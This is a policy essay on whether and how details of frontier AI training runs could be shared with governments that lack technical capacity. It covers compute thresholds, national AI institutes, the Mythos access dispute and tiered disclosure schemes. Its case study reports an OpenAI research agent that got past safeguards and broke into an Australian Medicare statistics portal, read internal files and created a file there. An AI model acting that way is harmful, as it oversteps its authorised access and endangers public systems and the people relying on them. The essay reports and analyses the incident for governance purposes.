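# Sharing information about frontier AI training with governments that lack technical capacity

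## What is a frontier training run, and which governments cannot see into one?

A frontier training run is the computation, lasting weeks or months, that produces one of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models of its time. Only a few companies do these runs, most of them in the United States and China, and they largely decide what outsiders learn about them. A company's home government, meaning the one with legal authority over it, may learn something about a run while it is under way. Most other governments learn of a new model when the public does.

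Sharing more information with governments that cannot see into a training run is difficult because many of them employ nobody who could collect or interpret it. The sharing would also be mostly one-way, since these governments would receive information about runs they have no power or expertise to examine and would have nothing comparable to send back.

### From random numbers to a working model

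A model of this kind is a very large collection of numbers, its parameters, arranged in a fixed structure called the architecture. The parameters start close to random. In the first stage, pre-training, a program feeds the model text in small pieces (tokens, each a word or part of one). The model predicts the next token, and the program measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After trillions of tokens, the model can plausibly continue almost any text, but that is not yet the same as answering a question or doing a job.

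In post-training, the next stage, developers show the model examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning. The model tries a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the program adjusts the model's parameters to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader can be a person, another model or an automatic check, such as whether a piece of software runs. Some tasks require the model to write and run code, so developers confine it to a closed-off computing environment, but the confinement does not always hold. According to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, it emerged in September 2026 that an OpenAI model had got past safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website. Australia was thus affected by the training of a model whose developer answers to the US government.

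Engineers measure the size of a run by its training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses. Each operation is a single multiplication or addition. Frontier runs use more than 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by twenty-five zeros. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates this scale with the NVIDIA A100, a data-centre chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second. One A100 at full speed completes about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, so a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 530,000 chip-weeks, or about 40,000 chips running at full speed for three months. Newer chips are several times faster, but chips in a real run also spend much of their time waiting for data, so tens of thousands of chips is still a reasonable rough estimate.

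The chips also have to be close together. Each one works on part of the data or part of the model, and they must exchange results at every step before the next can begin. Slow links would leave most of them idle. Developers therefore concentrate a run in one or a few large data centres, sometimes their own and sometimes those of a compute provider, a company that owns clusters of AI chips and rents them out.

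### Why regulators count operations

For the most common model designs, a rule of thumb gives the training compute in advance:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to make each prediction and four more to work out the corrections. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer chooses N and D before training starts, so it can estimate the total before there is a model to test for skill at chemistry or hacking.

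This is a large part of why lawmakers have adopted compute thresholds, amounts of training compute above which a law or policy imposes duties on the developer. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25, and a 2023 United States executive order, which President Trump has since revoked, set one of 10^26. Heim and Koessler add that training compute is easy to calculate and that a compute provider can confirm the figure without learning the model's design. Compute also rises with the cost of the run, so a threshold keeps small firms out of scope. Finally, compute is somewhat related to danger. Researchers have found statistical relationships, called scaling laws, between more training compute and lower prediction error, and models with lower error tend to be more capable, for harmful purposes as well as useful ones.

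Heim and Koessler, however, call training compute a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk. Some models trained with very large amounts of compute may raise no concern, and a specialised model trained with little might be dangerous. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute each year, which is a reason to lower a threshold over time. Meanwhile, the compute used in training runs has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, the largest run would go from just over a fixed threshold to ten times that threshold in about twenty months. Heim and Koessler conclude that regulators should use thresholds only as a first filter, to pick out models for closer examination.

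There is also some disagreement about whether to count post-training compute. Post-training can improve a model as much as a fivefold to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Heim and Koessler nevertheless proposed counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning, the further training of a pre-trained model, usually added only about 1% to the total. A recital of the EU's AI Act, however, includes fine-tuning. The argument for excluding it is weaker now. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, although more compute in the initial stage still helps. One of these techniques lets a model use more computing power while it works out an answer, and the training total doesn't include those operations.

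Two models with the same FLOP figure may therefore differ considerably in what they can do. An official who receives only that figure learns that the model probably deserves attention. To learn more, the official needs to know which training stages the developer counted and how the model performed in tests, and needs someone who can interpret that information.

### How few countries have a developer at home

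Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, documents that set out how a developer will manage the risks of more capable models. The count is only a rough guide to how many companies train frontier models, because it covers only those with a published policy, and it does not sort them by country. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all American, recur in accounts of government testing. Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American parent. *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (Ayush, 2026) reported in October that Sudeep Shrivastava, chief operating officer of the Indian government's IndiaAI Mission, spoke of the United States and China as the two countries in the lead.

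Many more countries use frontier models than produce them. Bengio and colleagues count at least 700 million weekly users of the leading systems, including more than half the population in some countries. Across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, the share is probably still below 10%. Even so, the governments whose citizens, banks and ministries are exposed to these models far outnumber those that could call in a frontier developer's management for questions.

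### Four kinds of capacity

"Technical capacity" is a loose term for four things. A government needs legal power to demand information from a developer, and staff who can interpret it. It needs a secure way to store the information, because details of a training run are valuable to competitors and spies. It also needs the ability to act on what it learns, whether by restricting a model, warning its banks or patching its own computers. Governments seldom have all four, and which ones they lack can be surprising.

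Britain is strong on staff. Its AI Security Institute is an AI safety institute, a government-backed body that tests advanced models and advises on their risks. In May 2026 it had roughly 100 employees and £360 million in public funding, according to The Indian Express. Many of its staff come from the intelligence agencies, and it already works with national security bodies, so it can presumably keep sensitive information secret. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026 for fear of its hacking abilities, the institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive access for safety testing. It published its findings six days after the announcement.

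But the institute has no regulatory power, and its researchers do not receive information about how companies train the top models. They attack a model from the outside, often successfully, and tell the developer what they found, but the institute cannot order the developer to fix a flaw. So even the best-equipped testing body outside the United States cannot see into a training run, because it lacks the legal authority, though it has the expertise.

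Few governments could copy the British approach at short notice. Press accounts of the institute's funding differ somewhat, probably because they cover different periods. Mint's *AI oversight* gives £240 million granted in 2025 and an annual budget of about £66 million, and AFP reports a further £120 million announced in October 2026. The institute is expensive on any of these figures. Salaries below the senior leadership reach £145,000 a year, and The Indian Express found that many of the staff had turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there. A finance ministry in a poor country would recruit from the same small pool of people.

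The United States has the reverse problem. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based there, so its government is better placed than any other to compel disclosure, but its testing body is small and has no permanent leader. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. One director lost the job within days of starting in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Under President Biden, the leading companies shared details of their models with the centre by voluntary agreement, and the safety pact President Trump asked companies to join in September 2026 is also voluntary.

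CAISSI has also stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why. This affects other governments, because any of them could read a published evaluation without a treaty or a security clearance. The administration was also planning to transfer three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, and the Associated Press later found that officials had been asked to report there informally. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings. Others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money. If so, the American government might become better able to act on what it knows while telling other governments less.

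A country can be counted as having an AI safety institute before the institute is operational, as India has been. The Indian Express lists India with Australia, Canada, China, France, Japan and Singapore among the countries that have formed bodies similar to Britain's. India's IT ministry announced an AI Safety Institute in January 2025 and advertised for a director in May 2026. On 1 October 2026, Rudra Chaudhuri wrote in a Hindustan Times commentary that no Indian body was dedicated solely to testing the models that companies release to Indian users. Chaudhuri was arguing for faster action and had reason to emphasise the shortcomings, but officials do not contradict him. A week later, Shrivastava said the institute had yet to be formally constituted, and Mint's *AI governance* (2026) says efforts to make it operational are under way.

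India can still act on a warning from abroad, even without a working institute of its own. In April 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, the finance minister called a meeting on the risk to banks and told them to take precautions, according to The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model*. India's cyber emergency team, CERT-In, has since obtained access to Mythos, but it keeps its experiments small to avoid exposing sensitive government data to a model on somebody else's servers. A developer would have a similar worry about its own data if a foreign ministry asked for the details of a training run. A government therefore needs secure storage to get the information at all, and it can lack that even if it has good engineers.

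Most states have no AI safety institute. The Indian Express lists nine countries that do, including Britain and the United States. The list may well be incomplete, but even twice as many would leave out the great majority of the United Nations' 193 members. Some of the countries missing from it, including Indonesia, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda, nominated experts to the panel that advised Bengio and colleagues. This let them contribute to a synthesis of existing research but did not give them access to any company's training records. They may still be able to act, because a measure such as taking a website offline requires no AI specialists once somebody has explained why it is urgent. On 22 October 2026, AFP reports, governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models uncovered critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that much of the web runs on.

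Governments in this position appear to have no standing arrangement for receiving information about training runs, though two states could have a confidential agreement. Leaders' public requests also suggest that no such arrangement exists. When the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI safety and incidents, Shrivastava responded that India and other countries should have a part in such consultations. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham named transparency from developers towards governments as one of four guardrails the world still needs, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He hopes the G20 countries will sign a compact on AI in November 2027.

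## What would a receiving government gain, and why would anyone send it the information?

Information about a frontier training run helps a receiving government only if it changes a decision the government makes. If a minister learns in January that an American company will finish a very large model in March, but then does what she would have done anyway, her government has gained nothing and must still keep the information secret. The decisions most likely to change concern cyber defence, purchasing, data centres and negotiation, and the case is strongest for cyber defence.

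### What a government could do with a few months' notice

Official advice on preparing for frontier AI consists largely of ordinary security work, which an agency can do without knowing who is training which models. NCSC New Zealand's *How to Act Now to Prepare for Frontier AI* recommends that organisations replace or isolate old systems and install patches automatically where this would cause little disruption. The Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of five English-speaking countries, gave much the same advice in a joint warning, according to Defence Connect's *AI is ‘rapidly transforming’ cyber security risk, Five Eyes agencies warn*. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reported that the Australian government has told its agencies they can stay protected without access to the most advanced models.

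Advance notice would mainly change when a government strengthens its cyber defences. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* recommends patching more often and accepting that public websites will sometimes go down briefly during urgent repairs. These measures cost money and annoy the public, so few organisations can keep them up at full intensity all year. A government that expected a model with strong hacking skills in March could repair its most exposed systems by February, put extra staff on call and tolerate more downtime for a few weeks.

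The value of those weeks depends on how quickly attackers move. According to the advice that iTnews describes, the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation is falling from days to hours. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said it had fallen from two and a half years to about ten hours, according to the news aggregator Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The starting points are so far apart that the two figures probably measure different things, but both end in hours. A government that starts preparing on the day a model is released may therefore be too late. But a developer can only predict a model's skills before training ends, so some early warnings would be false alarms.

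Notice could also affect what a government buys. A tax office about to sign a three-year contract for an AI helpline would want to know that the supplier expects to replace the underlying model in six months. It could ask for a shorter contract, or for the right to test the new model before the helpline switches over. It might still lose access to a model unexpectedly. Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) reported that Anthropic halted access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026 after an export order from the US government. A schedule of training runs would not have predicted that order, so a second supplier is the better precaution against such a loss.

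A country with large data centres has to decide what conditions to attach to land, electricity and permits. From outside, it can't tell whether a building full of AI chips is training a new model or only running finished ones for customers. During a frontier training run, the building holds a partly trained model that foreign spies might want to steal, and it may need a steady supply of power for months. A host government that knew of the run in advance could insist on stronger security, plan the power supply and require the operator to report accidents.

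Finally, a government negotiates better when it knows what models a developer will have next year. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, spent months seeking access to Mythos, the Anthropic model with unusual hacking abilities. When ENISA was testing Mythos 5 in September 2026, Mythos 5.1 already existed, but ENISA would not receive it, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). If the EU's negotiators had known a successor was coming, they could have asked for terms that covered it, though Anthropic might have refused.

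### An OpenAI agent in an Australian health portal

The best-documented case of a government receiving information late is from Australia, where an OpenAI model hacked a health statistics website. OpenAI had asked an internal AI agent, a model that carries out a series of actions on its own, to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system. This account comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in Australia's parliament.

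| Date in 2026 (Australian eastern time) | Days since the breach | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | 0 | The agent breaks into the portal at about 4 or 5 a.m., still 18 June in California |
| By 12 August | 54 | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past agent activity |
| 10 September | 83 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | 84 | The agency's security staff find the email |
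| 15 September | 88 | The agency confirms the flaw, tells the Australian Signals Directorate and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | 92 | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| 10 November | 144 | The government accepts all 18 recommendations of a Rapid Review |

A flaw in the portal let the agent send instructions to the server through the public page without a password. The agent read parts of some internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The delay was arguably worse than the breach, because the portal stayed online for 88 days after the agent found a way in, and anyone else who discovered the flaw during that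 time could have used it.

OpenAI said it had spent the weeks between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It then emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. Head Topics reports that Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, so the company may well have had a better route.

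More than 82 of the 88 days passed before OpenAI sent the email, so the company accounts for most of the delay. But the government was slow to pass the news on internally. Services Australia took five days to tell the Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. On the ninth day, a minister's adviser asked whether Services Australia had involved the AI Safety Institute. Services Australia's security chief said no, because the first job had been to verify and contain the flaw. National auditors had already found Services Australia's arrangements for handling cyber incidents only "partly effective", according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024).

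Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, said afterwards that companies should report incidents promptly, completely and to the right address, and that OpenAI had not done so. The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI* relays his remarks from Australia's ABC. His test is sensible, but the email was more complete than his criticism suggests. It described the flaw, listed what the agent had done, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Using a better address would have saved a day and a half, while sending the same email in mid-August would have saved about four weeks.

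It is less clear that advance notice of a training run would have helped. OpenAI says the agent was working on an internal evaluation, so a report giving the size, dates and location of a run might not have covered it. A description of the company's safeguards could have been more useful. An official who read that OpenAI was letting internal models use the open internet with reduced safeguards would have had good reason to ask which websites the models could reach and whom the company would call if a model misbehaved.

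The Rapid Review's third recommendation is that the government "consider" requiring AI incidents to be reported within a set time (Bot Mutiny, *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026). The review doesn't itself create this requirement (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026), though the government plans a law. The government published the recommendations without the findings, so outsiders can't tell how the reviewers divided the blame between OpenAI and Services Australia.

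The Australian case is weak evidence about poorer states. Services Australia has a 24-hour operations centre and penetration testers, who attack its systems to find weaknesses. It could also call on the Signals Directorate, which issued more than 4,400 warnings in a year, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026). A small health ministry with one overworked network administrator might never have opened the email. Or the administrator might have taken the portal offline within the hour, with no executives to consult and no way to investigate further. The Australian case doesn't show which is more likely. The breach was also minor, and the same offices might have handled a serious one faster.

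### Could a developing country host a frontier run?

A country with no frontier developer could still matter a great deal if somebody trained a frontier model on its territory. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, made this part of a wider case that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could affect whether AI causes a global catastrophe. The three wrote for the ILINA Program, a research group whose work covers AI governance and the Global South. They argue that a country's domestic decisions will matter if at least one of several conditions holds:

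- it builds its own supercomputers capable of training highly capable AI;
- developers train such models through cloud services, and some of the crucial data centres are on its soil;
- developers keep releasing powerful models openly, so that people there can modify them;
- training still depends on human feedback, and the country supplies many of the people who rate the models' answers.

The paper's example for the first condition is India, which had built 18 supercomputers under a national programme, four of them on the Top500 list of the world's fastest machines. This is weak evidence in 2026, when a frontier training run uses tens of thousands of AI chips. The Top500 ranks machines by a test of scientific calculation, so a place on the list does not show that a country can train a frontier model.

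Cloud data centres are a more plausible way for a country to become a host, but much of the evidence concerns ambitions. Australia wants leading AI companies to build data centres there for training frontier models, and India and South Korea are developing large facilities, according to Head Topics' *Australia AI Security Review Mandates Incident Reporting and Local Datacenters*. If a rich country with a stable government is still trying to attract this investment, a poorer one probably can't count on it. Some frontier developers may have clusters abroad, but the argument applies only to the countries that host them.

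A government would not automatically learn much by hosting a cluster. A foreign company could own the chips, employ the engineers and encrypt the data, and its home government could restrict what it told the host. The host would control the land, the permits and probably the electricity. This would give it real leverage but only crude oversight, because it could shut down the building without knowing what was happening inside. It would gain more from a training report than almost any other receiving government, since it could act on the contents directly.

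The other two conditions do not require a cluster. The condition about human feedback has probably weakened, because other models and automatic checks can now do grading that once needed people. The condition about open models still matters, because someone who modifies an open model might remove its safeguards. A government worried about that would want the original developer's test results more than the date of the training run.

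Abungu and colleagues also make a diplomatic argument, which depends much less on where the chips are. Developing countries have often shaped international rules, for example by insisting that public health should come before intellectual property rights. Abungu and colleagues ask what would happen if these countries came to see highly capable AI as crucial to their development. Presumably many would oppose limits on it. A government that wants their support for such limits has a reason to show them the evidence of danger, including what developers find during training.

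### The objection that this is the wrong priority

Many governments already use algorithms that no independent expert has examined, and some of these affect people's lives more directly than a model in training does. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) cites a count of 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector, in areas such as social protection, health and justice. It identifies fewer than 20 independent audits and assessments published in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia.

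One of the paper's examples is a child-welfare system in an unnamed Latin American country. It scores 3.9 million children for risk using 280 variables from government records. Eticas, an auditing organisation whose foundation published the paper, examined the system in 2019 and 2020 and concluded that in practice it detected poverty. The system often scored children from groups absent from its training data. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the report was never published. In Buenos Aires, the law restricted a facial recognition system to searches for people on a list of fugitives. Court-ordered examinations found that the authorities had run searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the list.

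Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that AI safety institutes will not fill this gap, because governments designed them to study frontier models. They think developing countries lack money for audits and an obligation to conduct them, rather than capacity, which is the usual explanation. Auditors appear where somebody pays for audits, and no major funder of these systems currently requires one. Brazil's national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion through 2028 but allocates less than 0.5% to oversight. Galdon Clavell and Magaard want development banks and philanthropic funders to make independent evaluation a condition of their money.

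Eticas would benefit from more demand for audits, and much of the paper's evidence comes from its own work. The count of published audits may miss some, and governments may have checked systems without publishing the results. Even so, the paper's central complaint is hard to dismiss. If a finance ministry has two AI specialists, they would probably help more citizens by examining the welfare system than by reading reports from California about frontier training. Those reports would not help much with the welfare system, because a model that predicts risk from government records is usually a small program with no connection to a frontier run.

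Auditing a government's own algorithms and responding to notices about frontier models need not compete for the same staff. A proper audit requires data, access to the system and months of work. If a notice says that a model with dangerous hacking skills will be available next month, somebody only has to read a page and call the people who run the country's computers. Countries that have chosen not to use frontier AI also face the threat. An OpenAI agent visited Services Australia's portal without the agency's invitation, and an audit of the agency's own algorithms would have given no warning of the visit.

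There is also some overlap, and it will grow if ministries build services on frontier models. An auditor examining a medical chatbot would want to know which languages the developer had tested and what faults it had found. But this reply supports sharing only if the information is brief enough to use. The objection would still hold for a 200-page technical report sent to a ministry with two specialists.

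### What the sender gets out of it

A developer that volunteers information takes on the risks alone. A leak could help its competitors, and an honest account of a failure could bring bad publicity while a more secretive rival avoids attention. A legal duty removes part of this disadvantage by binding the rival as well. This may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament in October 2026 that they would welcome laws requiring them to report data breaches by their agents (Okaz, *أستراليا تفرض رقابة مشددة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بعد اختراق حكومي*). They acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to report.

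This is useful evidence about what companies are willing to say, but not very strong evidence about what they want. OpenAI was speaking soon after an embarrassing breach. Both companies also had other business with the Australian government, which had refused to exempt their model training from copyright law. They were talking about breaches that had already happened, and a promise to describe a training run before it finishes would give away much more.

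Market access is a firmer motive. Australia's planned standards would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate there, with financial penalties, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties, according to Head Topics. A company that values its Australian customers would therefore have a commercial reason to report. A poor country with few paying customers can't make the same threat, because a developer might leave. Countries could bargain as a group. The African Union already has an AI strategy that covers its 55 member states, but that is still far from a common condition of entry to their markets.

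Companies also save work when governments ask for the same thing. Suppose 190 governments each wanted a two-day briefing from a specialist on one training run. That would take 380 working days, or most of two years for one person. A single standard report would take about as much work to write for 190 governments as for one. Most of the work would be answering follow-up questions, especially from governments whose staff had never seen such a report.

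A home government has somewhat different reasons to share. If it imposes strict rules on training, it won't want companies to escape them by moving to a country with none. Abungu and colleagues quote a warning from Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman that AI governance is only as good as the worst-governed country. Sharing information with possible hosts, and helping them adopt similar rules, would leave fewer countries without rules. A home government can also share as a diplomatic favour, much as it might share intelligence about a terrorist threat, and expect some goodwill in return.

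A company that is slow to notify a government can quickly lose its goodwill. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to Altman personally about the Medicare notice, and OpenAI apologised in public. OpenAI would surely have lost less goodwill by phoning in August. However, a receiving government may worry about publicity as much as the sender does. Information Age reports that on 18 September, Services Australia's security chief wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to make the breach public unless both sides consented. A developer that wants credit for being open and a ministry that wants to avoid embarrassment may disagree about who else should know.

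### How Europe waited for Mythos

The European Union's experience with Claude Mythos Preview suggests that a large market, specialist regulators and an AI law are not always enough to get information from an American developer, though they should put the EU in a better position than almost any other outsider. When Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, it gave access to 12 American technology companies and about 40 other organisations. POLITICO then contacted officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe. Only Germany's confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, and it had not tested the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, which cites POLITICO.

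The German agency had been in contact with the company for a few weeks before the announcement, and its head said the conversations had given it meaningful insight into how the model worked. So private notice was possible, and a capable agency learned something from it even without access. A spokesman for the Dutch agency, however, said it was difficult to verify the real impact of the flaws Mythos had found without technical details, as Antena 3's *Mythos, AI-ul capabil de atacuri cibernetice la scară largă* reports from the same POLITICO article.

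The White House was also an obstacle. By May, Anthropic apparently wanted to give more organisations access, but White House officials had rejected its plan on security grounds, according to TechRadar's *EU to talk with Anthropic over access to Mythos AI Model*, which relays Bloomberg. The European Commission sent officials to San Francisco, and Anthropic offered ENISA access later that month. The terms remained unsettled, including what access Anthropic would gain to EU systems through the model, according to Diena.lt's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos*. This concern applies less to a written report, which can't collect data from the ministry that reads it.

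An American export order in June cut off ENISA but let some early testers, including the companies Cisco and Dragos, keep access to the preview version (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*). The Commission objected that the controls should not discriminate (Euronews, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, about five months after the first announcement. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had tested the original model in April, did not get Mythos 5.1, according to a single unnamed source in Business Standard.

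The dispute concerned access to a finished model, which is more sensitive in some ways than a page summarizing how the developer trained it, with dates and safeguards. Someone with access to Mythos can use it to find flaws in other people's software. The Commission might have obtained a summary sooner, but it would still have needed the company's cooperation and, if officials in Washington objected, the US government's. Regulatory strength does not seem to determine who gets access, since India's cyber emergency team has obtained access to Mythos while the country's AI safety institute is still being set up.

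### Offers from the United States and China

The United States and China are competing for the business and support of the developing countries that would ask for information about frontier AI. In July 2025, the Trump administration adopted a policy of exporting complete packages of American AI, from chips to applications, to friendly countries. The same month, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation and offered to share China's experience and products, particularly with the Global South.

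This competition makes some kinds of help easier to get. Both governments have a reason to offer equipment, training courses and cheap access to models, because a country that builds its public services on one side's technology will find it expensive to switch. A receiving government can use this to bargain, for example by making a safety briefing part of any agreement to buy chips or cloud services, as an airline expects a manufacturer to report faults in its aircraft.

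The same rivalry between the United States and China makes details of training runs harder to get. Officials in each country may fear that anything they send to a third country will reach the other, especially if the receiving government has weak security or uses the other side's equipment. A poor country might choose American chips and a Chinese telephone network because each was the cheapest available, then find that neither government trusts it with confidential information.

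Sharing also carries diplomatic meaning that has little to do with safety. If the United States warned about a Chinese model, or China about an American one, the warning could look like an attempt to win a sale. A receiving government without specialists cannot easily tell whether a warning is honest or commercial, so it may reasonably ignore warnings from both countries or believe the one that is paying for its data centre.

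Direct talks between the United States and China could reduce their mistrust of each other without informing anyone else. The AI incident channel that they agreed to set up in September 2026 is bilateral, so one could warn the other while a third country whose banks were at risk heard nothing. That risk is the practical case for India's request to take part in the consultations.

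## What could be told about a training run, and how much of it safely?

A company that is about to start a frontier training run already knows a great deal about it, because it has had to reserve the chips, arrange the electricity and plan the testing. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, lists eight things the company could report before training begins:

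- the dates on which training should start and end;
- the expected training compute, in FLOP;
- a description of the pre-training data;
- the model's expected capability and level of risk;
- how the company will monitor the model during training;
- the cluster's location, owner, energy source and total computing power;
- physical, personnel and cyber security measures;
- who will test the model, with what resources and for how many weeks.

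Belfield argues that writing this information down would cost very little compared with the training run, since the company already has all of it. That seems right, but a leak could cost much more, because a rival's chief engineer could learn things from these details that a ministry official would not.

### What a ministry would learn, and what a rival would

The finishing date is probably the most useful item to a government without specialists, because understanding it takes no technical knowledge. It gives the government a deadline for repairing its computers, even though the public release usually comes some weeks later. A rival developer could use the date to guess when the new model will go on sale, and bring its own launch forward.

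A non-specialist can learn little from the compute figure except whether the run crosses a legal threshold. A rival can use it to estimate what the company is spending. Belfield also sees it as a way to check whether the reported details of a run are consistent. Scaling laws relate the length of the run, the compute, the size of the dataset and the expected capability, so a specialist who has all four can check whether they fit and ask questions if they don't.

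One plain sentence about the training data could be enough. If the company says it has included biological sequence data, such as genetic code, a health ministry learns that the model may have dangerous skills in biology. A full list of datasets would add little for the ministry, but it would show rivals what data they lack and might give copyright owners evidence for a lawsuit. It would also show anyone who wanted to poison the data where to plant harmful material.

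A government without specialists has most to gain from learning the model's expected capability, if the company describes it in ordinary words. Officials can understand "We expect this model to find unknown flaws in common software" without help, but they would need someone to explain a grade on a company's own scale, such as an AI Safety Level or a Critical Capability Level. Rivals who saw either forecast would learn what they have to beat. Belfield accepts that models sometimes surprise their developers, which is why the list also includes monitoring plans. An official can learn from these whether anybody is testing the partly trained model and what result would make the company stop, but not whether the tests are any good. A very detailed plan could show an attacker which parts of the system nobody watches.

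Most governments have no use for the cluster's address unless the cluster is on their territory. The owner's name is more helpful, because they then know whom to ask. A saboteur would want the address, and Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, would give data-centre locations only to governments. Belfield doubts that locations can be kept secret, since satellites can see gas turbines and connections to power plants. Belfield also argues that a cluster drawing a gigawatt would be too big to make economic sense for anything except frontier training. This argument looks weaker now that models use more computing power to produce answers.

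A description of a company's locks, staff vetting and network defences would help a thief more than anyone else. Belfield suggests that the company publish only whether its security is good enough to meet its commitments, and give its home government the details, including its rating on a five-level scale devised by RAND, an American research organisation. A non-specialist could read the rating as a mark out of five, but would understand little of the other details.

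The names of the testers are the least sensitive item, because companies usually publish them after training. A ministry that knows the British institute will have eight weeks with the model can ask it for a plain account of the results. If the company has hired no testers, or given them only a week, the ministry has reason to worry. A rival would learn little from this information beyond a hint about the release date.

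None of the eight items on the list directly covers what the model can reach while it trains or whom to call if it breaks into something. Both facts matter to foreign governments, and they would probably have helped most in the Australian case.

### Home governments and everybody else

Belfield divides the information between the public and trusted actors such as home governments, following the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen AI companies made these commitments in May 2024, and more joined later. The companies agreed to assess risks before and during training, where appropriate, and to be open about how they do so. They can withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets more than the benefit to society justifies. They should still share that information with "trusted actors,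 including their respective home governments or appointed body".

The word "including" means OpenAI could also count Ghana's government as a trusted actor. But the wording doesn't require this, so foreign governments should expect the public version unless somebody creates a tier between it and the version for trusted actors.

Kolt and colleagues would want a government that receives reports to be impartial and to have good security, expertise and the ability to act. A ministry without specialists fails at least the expertise condition. These conditions are sensible for sharing a full account of a run's architecture and data, but too strict for a one-page notice. Several of the paper's authors worked at Google DeepMind, which has an interest in limiting who receives reports, although the paper argues for more reporting overall.

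Intelligence agencies already write for readers they only partly trust. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, point to the tearline, a portion of a classified report that gives a partner enough to act on without revealing sources or methods. American agencies also mark some documents "REL TO", followed by the countries or alliances allowed to receive them. Pistillo and Stix suggest a similar marking for AI safety institutes. The marking could also name individual countries, including some with no institute.

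### Thurnherr's two tests

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) offers a method for deciding what can go to a middle tier. The paper covers what the British and American AI safety institutes (AISIs) should tell an international network of similar bodies, which first met in November 2024.

For each piece of information that would be useful to share, the institute asks whether it might be proprietary, meaning that a company owns it and profits from keeping it private. The institute also asks whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or harm national security. Each answer can be yes, no or unclear, and the two answers together place the information in one of three classes.

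| Answers | Class | What the institute does | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two noes | "No Brainers" | Shares by default | Testing standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident, advice on building an institute |
| At least one "unclear", no "yes" | "Gray Area" | Decides case by case | Forecasts of capability and risk, detailed testing methods, test results after a model's release |
| At least one "yes" | "High Trust" | Withholds from the network for now, but may tell a close ally | A model's parameters, test results before release, detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

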